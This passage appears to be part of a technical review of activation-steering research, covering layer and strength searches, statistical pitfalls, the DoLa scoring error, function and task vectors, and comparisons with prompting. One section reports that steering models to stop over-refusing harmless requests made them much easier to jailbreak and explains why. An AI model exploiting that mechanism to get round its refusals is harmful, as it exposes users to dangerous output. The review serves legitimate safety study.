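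Steering at the top-ranked layer worked worst for hallucination, although the activations were well separated. On Llama, it raised the score from 36% to only 48%, while the full search reached 80%. For survival instinct, d′ was below 2, but the top-ranked layer did almost as well as the full search. A high d′ shows that a layer's activations differ between the two kinds of answer, but not that changing them will change the output. d′ is therefore useful for ranking layers within one behaviour, though even there it can miss the best one.

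Sycophancy on Llama was the only multiple-choice case in which the shortcut scored below the unsteered model. At the top-ranked layer, the score fell from 86% to 82%, or from 43 sycophantic answers to 41 out of 50, and trying three layers did not help. The full search reached 44, so steering had little effect at any setting it selected. The shortcut's recovered share was −200%, but only because the full search gained a single answer.

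### What 50 questions can distinguish

A proportion p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 questions, that is 7.1 points when accuracy is near 50% and 4.9 points when it is 86%. Even the smaller error is larger than the drop on sycophancy.

The winner's curse can be large when scores are this uncertain. Suppose all 110 configurations had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent. The highest of 110 normal draws is on average 2.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning validation score would average about 68%, which is 18 points too high. The expected excess would be about 12 points with 15 configurations and about 8 points with 5.

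The actual bias is smaller because all the configurations are tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers often produce the same answers, so there are far fewer than 110 independent tries. The true differences between layers can also be tens of points, so 50 questions are enough to separate good layers from useless ones. Luck matters most when several layers are good. A shortlist based on d′ saves computation and also reduces this problem, because d′ does not depend on the validation questions.

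Hundia and colleagues scored the chosen configuration on 50 new questions, which removes the upward bias. In the example with equal configurations, the chosen one would average 50% on the new questions. But testing on new questions doesn't fix a poor choice, and the test score is as uncertain as any other score from 50 questions. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 625 questions.

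For this reason, the pooled results are more informative than any single case. Over 750 test answers, the full search produced the target behaviour 34 more times than searching only the top three layers did, and 17 of those 34 came from hallucination. The shortcut seems to lose a little performance, mainly on hallucination. All three models have 8 or 9 billion weights, so the loss could differ in larger models or other families.

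### Open-ended answers

When the model writes a full answer, there is no single letter at which to record the activation. Hundia and colleagues produced pairs by giving the model two opposite system prompts, such as one telling it always to agree with the user and one telling it to put accuracy first. They then built vectors in three ways:

- from the average over all tokens of the answer
- from the last token before the answer begins
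- from the last token of the answer

They used 128 pairs to build each vector, 32 prompts for validation and 32 for testing. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The table gives these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the 15 combinations. Its last column gives the median share of the full search's gain recovered by the top layer and by the top three layers.

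| Activations used | Highest d′ | Top layer | Best of top three | Full search | Median recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over answer | 1.2–6.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 89%, 100% |
| Last token before answer | 5.2–29.3 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 80%, 99% |
| Last token of answer | 0.9–4.0 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 33%, 90% |

Hundia and colleagues call the average over the answer the most reliable choice for picking layers, and it has the highest recovered shares. But the last token before the answer gives better final scores once the search covers three or more layers. Nearly all of that advantage comes from survival instinct. The two methods are level when the search covers only one layer, so which one looks better depends partly on how many layers are searched.

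Values of d′ are not comparable across rows. Vectors from the token before the answer have by far the highest d′, perhaps because the two system prompts are easy to tell apart before the model has written anything. Even so, the layer where their d′ is highest can be a poor choice. For hallucination on Llama, that layer scored 0.44, while the full search scored 0.97.

The shortcut saves much more work here than in multiple-choice tests. A full search on the validation prompts produces 110 × 32 = 3,520 answers for each model and behaviour, and a judge scores each answer for behaviour and fluency. Searching only three layers produces 480. Hundia and colleagues allocated five hours on an A100 graphics processor for each combination of model, behaviour and method.

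They also tested whether a steered answer's position on the line could replace the judge in determining whether steering had worked. Position was almost perfectly accurate for the three multiple-choice behaviours with high d′, but close to chance for the other two and unreliable for open-ended answers.

### How other researchers searched

Herbster and colleagues ran a much larger search. They used system prompts that told a model to hide its mistakes or to dismiss a distressed user, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They tried every layer of the 70B Llama model and the 27B Qwen model, with five strengths for ordinary steering and seven for each of two new methods. The new methods change only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. They also compared steering all tokens with steering only the answer. On Llama, a full grid has 800 configurations for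 ordinary steering and 1,120 for each new method.

The paper describes no separate validation set, and the settings were apparently chosen on the same 112 honesty scenarios and 40 compassion prompts used for the reported scores. Luck could easily explain one new method's two-point lead over ordinary steering, but it cannot explain the main result, that ordinary steering raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100. MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, is a better test because the chosen settings were reused on it. The unsteered model scored 53.6% on MASK, ordinary steering 77.1%, and the new methods 81.2% and 75.5%.

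The range of strengths may have been too narrow for the new methods. For honesty, both methods did best at the highest strength tried on each model, so a higher strength might have done better.

Herbster and colleagues suggest limiting future searches to the middle layers and reusing the same strengths for new behaviours. Cui and Chen searched layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32, with separate validation and test data. For a model with 32 layers, they recommend starting at layer 14 or 16 with a strength of about 1. These defaults are reasonable starting points, but the chosen layers differ too much across the Llama and Qwen models for one default to replace a search.

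Layer and strength are also only part of the configuration. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) say they fixed 12 of 14 hyperparameters in the main experiments, although their table lists 15, four of which they varied. The fixed settings included the number of pairs, the token at which to record activations and the tokens to steer. The experiments of Hundia and colleagues show that the choice of recording token can change the result a great deal. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that other fixed values might have changed their findings.

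One paper avoided choosing a layer by steering at all layers at once. A smaller experiment in the paper compared this with steering at one layer, using the steered text to train a detector of unfaithful answers. The best detectors from the two methods were almost equally accurate, but the best strength was 0.7 for steering every layer and 9 for steering one.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed learning a vector's strength together with its direction. Bao and colleagues note that researchers usually generate hundreds of answers to choose a strength for each new vector. Joint training removes that step, but the researcher must first tune two learning rates and two starting sizes. Bao and colleagues do this once for a given layer of a model and reuse the values for later vectors, so the method saves work mainly for someone who needs many vectors.

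### What the search should optimise

A search that scores only the target behaviour can select a broken model. For example, Hundia and colleagues asked Gemma whether it would accept a change to its writing style. It agreed in fluent English at a steering strength of 2. At 10, it began repeating one phrase, but the judge still scored the answer 3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5.

To exclude such settings, they kept a configuration only if at least 29 of its 32 validation answers were at least somewhat fluent. With so few answers, a configuration that produces broken text 15% of the time would still have about a 27% chance of passing. They found that most configurations were either almost always fluent or mostly broken, so borderline cases were probably rare.

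Fluency filters do not detect a loss of knowledge. Herbster and colleagues required steered answers to keep at least 90% of the normal coherence score. One of their new methods passed with a score of 87, against 95 for the unsteered model with an honest system prompt. But the steered model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 66%.

The capability loss also complicates their comparison between methods. Ordinary steering reached an honesty score of 75 and lost about 13 points on MMLU. The other new method lost only about 3 points, but its honesty score was 62. Weaker ordinary steering might also have lost less, so a fairer test would compare the two methods' MMLU scores at equal honesty.

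Cui and Chen found similar damage when their search allowed very high strengths. Steering against sycophancy lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 points, and steering for truthfulness lowered it by 13. The search chose strengths of up to 32 for sycophancy and 8 for truthfulness. When they limited the strength to 5, the average loss across the two tasks fell to 9 points.

A researcher can instead combine several measures into one score. Deshpande and colleagues, who wanted varied examples for training detectors, recommend the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity:

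3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

The harmonic mean is low if any of the three scores is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. In their tests on sycophancy and unfaithfulness, steering success by itself was negatively correlated with detector quality. The harmonic mean was a better guide, but for unfaithfulness its correlation with detector quality was at most 0.27, compared with 0.60 for coherence alone. Diversity matters less for a chatbot than for training data, so a chatbot developer would need to combine the scores differently.

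Even a sensible combined score can miss damage to a closely related behaviour. Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They searched all layers, the last five token positions and several strengths. On 100 validation examples, they chose the configuration with the largest value of

compliance with harmless requests − compliance with harmful requests

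The table shows their results for difference-in-means, as percentages before and after steering. Safety is the share of answers that a classifier did not mark as harmful.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
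| Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety changed little for most models on plain harmful requests. With jailbreak prompts, it fell by 15 to 28 points. The other four steering methods that Goyal and Daumé tested also made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They found that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests also encourages compliance with the jailbroken request.

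The search could not avoid configurations that were vulnerable to jailbreaks because its validation examples contained no jailbreaks. Adding some would let it reject the most vulnerable configurations, although Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection might not extend to new attacks. Testing that would require kinds of jailbreaks that the search had not used.

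## Three steering methods tried on up to 36 models

Most steering experiments use only a few models. Hundia and colleagues tested three, Goyal and Daumé four, and Herbster and colleagues two. A method may therefore have succeeded because of the models its developers happened to choose. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Steering off Course* for three methods that had first worked on a handful of models. They tested DoLa on ten models, and function vectors and task vectors on up to 36. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion weights and came from 14 families, counting each generation of Llama separately.

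DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. The other two methods make a model perform simple word tasks, so their results are only indirectly relevant to safety.

### How DoLa works

Normally only the last layer's activations determine the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's output step to an earlier layer instead, which gives the probabilities the model would assign if it stopped there. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compared the two sets of probabilities. They reasoned that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be correct. DoLa scores each token x by

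score(x) = log [ q_final(x) / q_early(x) ]

and a softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. The early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would choose "Seattle". The ratios of final-layer to early-layer probability are 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia", so DoLa chooses "Olympia", which is correct.

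Ranking tokens by ratio can also favour nonsense. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 and would rank above both cities. DoLa therefore excludes tokens whose final probability is less than α times that of the most likely token. With α = 0.1, the cut-off in this example is 0.05.

DoLa's two hyperparameters are the cut-off α and the bucket, the range of layers from which it can choose the early layer. For each token, DoLa picks the layer in the bucket whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.

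### DoLa on ten models

Chuang and colleagues kept α at 0.1 and chose among two to four buckets for each of four sizes of Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tried four buckets at α = 0.1, then five more values of α with the best bucket, for nine configurations per model.

The table gives their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The metric, MC1, is the share of questions on which the model scores the correct answer above all the wrong ones.

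| Model | Unsteered | DoLa, α = 0.1, best bucket | DoLa, best of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
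| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

After the hyperparameter search, DoLa improved the scores of Llama 1 7B and, to a lesser extent, Pythia. Five models' scores did not change, and three got worse. Qwen 2 72B lost five points, and none of its nine configurations came close to the unsteered score.

The comparison favoured DoLa because Da Silva and colleagues chose its best configuration by MC1 score on the same questions they used to report results. This selection could raise DoLa's score by chance but not the baseline's, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing.

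Small differences in the table deserve little weight. A score near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.016, and three of the unsteered scores differ by about 0.02 or more from those given elsewhere in the paper. The largest discrepancy is for Qwen 2 7B, which has an unsteered score of 0.39 in one place and 0.355 in another. Using the lower score would turn its loss into a gain. But that score is probably a copying error, because it and the model's two other baseline scores there are identical to DoLa's scores with the lower half of the layers.

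The search mattered a good deal for DoLa. Seven of the ten models did best with α = 0, which removes the cut-off. In a multiple-choice test, the model scores answers it might never have written, and the cut-off heavily penalizes any answer containing an unlikely word, even if the answer is true.

### The scoring error

Llama 1 7B had also reached 0.32 in the original paper, but with α = 0.1. Da Silva and colleagues traced the difference to a mistake in how Chuang and colleagues scored the answers.

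An answer usually has several tokens, and its score is the sum of their log-probabilities. These are never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and added up the raw log-ratios, which were positive, so each extra token raised the total. A false answer of three tokens at 0.5 each would score 1.5, while a true answer of ten tokens at 0.4 each would score 4. The correct answer is the longest in many TruthfulQA questions, so the mistake often led to the right choice.

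To show how strong this effect is, Da Silva and colleagues took the unsteered models, shifted their raw output scores to make them all positive, added 20 to each, and again skipped the softmax. Without any contrast between layers, this raised Llama 1 7B's MC1 score from 0.26 to 0.32, as much as DoLa did.

A second metric, MC2, measures how much of the total probability falls on correct answers. The original paper reported that DoLa raised MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64 for Llama 1 7B. With correct scoring and the best settings, DoLa reached 0.52, so about half the gain remained. On MC1, correct scoring at the original settings left no gain.

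The original results for larger models may have the same problem. DoLa's reported MC2 scores fell between 0.62 and 0.65 at all four sizes of Llama 1, although the unsteered scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.50. Adding the constant levelled scores similarly in the later experiment, bringing nine of the ten models to between 0.58 and 0.68. Da Silva and colleagues did not rescore the larger Llama 1 models, so the size of any error there is unknown. On MC1, even the original paper showed a clear gain only at 7B. The 13B and 65B models gained less than a point, and the 33B model lost one.

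Some of the evidence for DoLa does not depend on this mistake. On FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the accurate continuation of a news article, DoLa still raised Llama 1 7B's score from 58% to 63% with correct scoring. The other nine models gained at most one point, and Pythia lost three. Chuang and colleagues also reported gains of 12 to 17 points for Llama 1 when a judge model rated how true and informative its freely written answers were. Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat that test because OpenAI had withdrawn the judge.

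### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can often infer a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it will probably write "slow". Function vectors and task vectors are meant to capture what the model has inferred, so that it can perform the task without the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. Their procedure has four steps:

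1. Record each head's average output on prompts with correct examples.
2. Run the model on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Rank the heads by this rise and add up the average outputs of the top n. The sum is the function vector.
4. Add the vector to the activation at one layer while the model reads a prompt without examples.

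With ten heads, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, rose from 5.5% to 57.5% on six word tasks. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave the model examples followed by a dummy question and saved the activation at the arrow that ended the prompt. They then replaced the activation at the same layer and position in a prompt without examples with this task vector. Across seven models from three families, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples.

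Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They tried every layer. For function vectors, they also tried eight values of n, from 2 to 1,024 heads, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads therefore has 2,048 function vector configurations per task.

The next table shows the percentage of all combinations of model and task in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

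| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, every layer tried | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The search more than doubled the share of cases in which function vectors recovered at least 90%. Some of that increase is probably luck, because the researchers chose the best configuration and reported its result using the same 50 word pairs. A configuration with a true accuracy of 80% will score 90% or more on 50 pairs about 5% of the time, and the search tried many configurations on each model. The defaults were also slightly lower than the original ones for some models. Todd and colleagues had used 50 heads for Llama 2 13B, while the later default allowed 2 or 16.

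Even with these advantages, function vectors failed to recover half of the accuracy in 24% of cases.

### Results by family and size

The performance of function vectors showed almost no pattern by model size. They worked reasonably well in OLMo 2 but gave mixed results in Gemma 2, where they did especially poorly at 27B, the largest size. Translation from English into other languages was difficult for many models.

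The number of heads needed also varied by model. On capital cities, GPT-J came close to its best result with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B did not respond until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and its results kept improving up to 512 heads.

Task vectors were more reliable in large models. They worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights but failed on many tasks in Qwen 2 7B. The test excluded Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 for software reasons, so it did not cover Gemma 2 27B, on which function vectors had performed so badly.

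Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat model, improved the average results of function vectors but usually left those of task vectors the same or worse. Someone who compared the methods only on chat models could therefore rank them differently from someone who used base models.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) offers separate evidence of a family effect. It tested Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Function vectors reproduced the main findings, but the researchers could not get them to work on Gemma 3 without examples. The researchers used 16 to 80 heads, and using more might have helped, as it did with Mistral.

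### Wrong assumptions or too narrow a search

Da Silva and colleagues argue that all three methods rest on assumptions about a model's internals that hold only in some models. A competing explanation is that the methods would work in more models if researchers tried more settings. The evidence differs between the methods.

DoLa assumes that the model builds up factual knowledge gradually, so that an early layer contains a plausible but less accurate answer. Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA and found that in most models, the correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities until a late layer, where they rose together. In those models, the early layers give DoLa nothing useful to contrast with the later ones.

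If the early layer gives every token the same probability c, the score is log q_final(x) − log c. With α = 0, the softmax removes the constant and returns the final layer's original probabilities, so DoLa changes nothing. Mistral and OLMo behaved almost exactly as predicted. At their best settings, each model's MC1 score was the same as without steering, and its MC2 score differed by no more than 0.0005.

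However, the search covered only 9 of 24 possible combinations, because Da Silva and colleagues varied α only for the bucket that had performed best at α = 0.1. Llama 1 7B succeeded with the upper half of the layers and α = 0, but they did not try that combination on the six other small models, where different buckets had performed best. Similar settings lowered the scores of Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B, which makes a large missed gain less likely. Testing the combination on the six small models would show whether there was one and would take little compute.

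For function vectors, the two explanations overlap. The original method assumed that a few heads carry the task, so researchers searched only small values of n. The assumption was wrong in Mistral, and a wider search made up for it. The rise from 20% to 52% in the table shows that default settings caused many of the failures. The cases that still failed after thousands of configurations are better evidence against the method itself.

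The only setting for a task vector is the layer, and the search covered every layer. More searching of the same kind therefore cannot make task vectors work, though modifying the method might.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) limits how far the explanation for DoLa applies. In six models from three families, function vectors often worked even when the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any intermediate layer. They worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. When the logit lens finds no answer in the early layers, that is a problem for DoLa, which uses those readings directly, but the layers may still contain usable information.

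Some failures may depend on the individual prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into types. In the most common type (30 to 90% of failures, depending on the model family), the activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. If so, a better layer or strength might not help. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the layer was very sensitive to small disturbances and steering had almost no effect, so trying a different layer would be reasonable.

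It is still unclear why the models' internals differ. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layers, heads, vocabulary and other design features and found no pattern. They also suspected that a second phase of training on higher-quality text might explain the difference, but OLMo's published training checkpoints already showed the late rise in probabilities after 100 billion tokens, long before that phase. This result from one model doesn't rule out the explanation for others.

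### Steering refusal at three sizes

The practical question for safety is whether steering that works on a small model also works on a large one. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this within one model family in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They built difference-in-means vectors for refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models and added them at each layer in turn. Each test question offered a refusal and a harmful answer as options A and B.

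The effect shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarized the largest effect at each size as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of weights in billions. This gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Nearly all of the decline therefore lies between the two smaller models, and the curve predicts almost no further change above 13B. It has three adjustable constants and only three data points, so it cannot test whether the decline is really exponential.

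Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers of a larger model weaken the vector's effect. But they did not search over steering strengths, and a strength that is large enough for a 7B model may be too small for a 70B one.

### What changes when strength is searched

Hao, Panda and colleagues, including Ali, provide evidence for that possibility in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025). They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B on personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking, using strengths from −10 to 10.

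On multiple-choice questions, both models reached the same peak effect, averaged over all the behaviours. Steering increased the target behaviour at strengths between 0 and 2 in the 8B model and between 0 and 6 in the 70B model. At a low fixed strength, the larger model would have seemed harder to steer. This probably explains at least part of the decline in Llama 2, though refusal was not among the behaviours and the two studies used different generations of Llama.

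It is unclear whether steering reduces capability less in larger models. Hao and colleagues conclude that it does, because the 70B model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. Yet at a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, accuracy on MMLU rose by 3.7% for the 8B model and fell by 8.4% for the 70B. A strength of 2 is also a smaller fraction of the 70B model's useful range, so a comparison at equal behavioural effect might be even less favourable to the larger model.

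When Hao and colleagues applied the same vectors to realistic prompts outside the dataset used to create them, the vectors had no clear effect on either model. The equal peaks therefore show that both models can be steered on multiple-choice questions like those in the dataset, but not that either can be steered in ordinary use.

### Larger models and other families

A large model may also correct itself partway through a steered response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models ordinary questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer. It did this in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B.

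For each vector, McKenzie and colleagues searched for the strength at which the model's first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. This was better than using a single fixed strength because the models started from similar levels of disruption. But the 70B model differs from the others in more than size, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. The three Gemma models allow a comparison within one family, and the rate stayed below 1% at every size.

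Herbster and colleagues' experiments with honesty and compassion showed that steering can work in large models. But their two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B, differ in both size and family, so the experiments cannot show whether size or family caused the differences in the best layer for steering and in capability loss.

Research on sycophancy has the same difficulty. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) searched layers and strengths in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, so every change of size was also a change of family. It also had a scoring problem much like DoLa's. Very strong steering made a model answer "Agree" to almost every question, even when the sycophantic answer was to disagree. Measured sycophancy on those questions fell, although the model's written answers were still strongly sycophantic.

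Whether a steering vector for one form of a behaviour also works on another form can depend on the model family. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built separate vectors for agreeing with a user's false facts and agreeing with a user's opinions. In a Gemma model, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about equally well on both forms. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector could shift opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with only 19 for the factual vector. A developer who tested one vector only on Gemma might conclude that it controls sycophancy in general, although on Llama it mostly controls one kind.

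## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can often change a model's behaviour by prompting it or fine-tuning it on examples. A new steering method can therefore beat every earlier one and still do worse than a one-sentence prompt. *AxBench* (2025) scored steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task and concluded that steering was far behind. Other researchers responded with better ways of choosing or training the steering vectors, which raised the scores considerably, but they searched far more settings for steering than for the prompt.

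### Scoring steering and prompting on one scale

In each test, a model has to work a concept into its answers to unrelated requests. If the concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos" and the request is about noble houses in a fantasy series, a good answer might compare the houses' fortunes to a card game. Most of the concepts are topics like this one, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety behaviours.

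The concepts are descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many features respond to a recognizable topic, and researchers can use such a feature as a steering vector. There are 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

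The main methods were:

- prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction for the concept and the researchers place it before the request
- LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that learns small changes to the activations at four layers
- ReFT-r1, which learns one steering direction per concept from labelled examples
- difference-in-means
- the sparse-autoencoder feature that matches the concept

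A judge model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score 0. Each concept came with ten requests. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five of the requests, kept the best one and reported its score on the other five.

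| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA scored about 0.6 on the 9B model. LoReFT matched prompting on the 2B model, but prompting scored 0.3 points higher than LoReFT on the 9B model. Researchers who tested only the 2B model would not have seen this difference.

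Prompting scored higher than the steering methods even though it had one try per concept and they had 14, so giving both the same number of tries would probably have widened its lead. However, the steering layers were fixed in advance, and difference-in-means scored twice as high at layer 20 of the 9B model as at layer 31. Each layer was tested on a different list of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both, so the layer probably explains most of the gap.

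### How narrow the range of strengths can be

An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows one reason sparse-autoencoder features score poorly. It used a layer 15 feature that responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower to try to make the model bring up the tower in every answer, but the right steering strength depended on the request.

| Request | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive nonsense |
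| Ideas for starting a business | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the tower |

In a sweep over steering strengths on 50 prompts, results were best when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer. The model behaved normally at much lower strengths and wrote strings such as "E E E E" at much higher ones.

At the best strength, the answers to 400 new prompts had average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the request and 0.78 for fluency. The average score was 0.44. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, with strengths chosen by a search algorithm, improved the score only marginally. A single handwritten system prompt, with no search, scored 1.67.

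The reported score of 0.44 comes from computing a harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging. Taking the harmonic mean of the three average ratings would instead give 1.00, more than twice as high. The per-answer score is lower because an answer that mentions the tower in broken English gets no credit, and neither does a fluent answer that never mentions it.

### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the features in *AxBench* were poorly chosen. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but steering with a feature that detects a topic may not make the model write about that topic. A feature at layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary", but strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Moderate steering with a feature for "hair"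 at layer 22 produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues took the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates with each feature. They steered the model strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), with P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here r is the rank of the most likely of the 20 tokens, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept. The researchers then removed the features with low output scores and averaged the steering scores of the rest. The table gives their results on Gemma 2 9B.

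| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| New run, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| New run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as nearly threefold, but much of it appeared before they removed any features. At layer 31, the new run accounts for 0.247 of the 0.330-point gain, and selecting features accounts for the other 0.083. At layer 20, selecting features accounts for most of the gain.

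Arad and colleagues suggest that their new run scored higher because they drew different requests or because judge models are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini. The order of averaging may also have raised the score. They averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean of those averages. This never gives a lower score than taking each answer's harmonic mean first and then averaging, and it can give a much higher one.

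The scores of all the other methods were copied from the original benchmark. If the new procedure had raised ReFT-r1's score at layer 31 by even a third as much as it raised the score of the unfiltered features, ReFT-r1 would have stayed ahead. The other methods were also scored on every concept, while the average for the filtered features excluded the concept of each removed feature. In a broader sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. A fairer test would score every method on the remaining concepts, or find a replacement for each removed feature.

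The output score itself seems useful. In the broader sample, removing features with low output scores roughly doubled how often the model wrote the intended words, while removing features at random brought no significant improvement. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features with the highest statistical association with a behaviour were not the best for steering.

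Each chosen feature still needs its own search for a steering strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten this search by measuring how close a feature's direction is to those of other features. This measure partly predicted how much steering the feature would need, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, it predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

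### Training better vectors

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, kept the simple form of a steering vector but changed how they trained it. Four of the five had also worked on *AxBench*. Their method, RePS, adapts the SimPO loss to pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept (y_c) and one without (y). With the vector added to the activations, training raises

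β⁺ log p(y_c|x)/|y_c| − log p(y|x)/|y|

The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. A second term trains for the opposite effect, so that the ordinary answer becomes more likely when the vector's direction is removed from the activations.

They also drew a random strength for each training step. Earlier researchers had trained vectors at a strength of 1 and varied it only after training. Bao and colleagues later steered only four prompt tokens, using a method that learns the strength along with the direction. The next table shows how these changes affected the scores.

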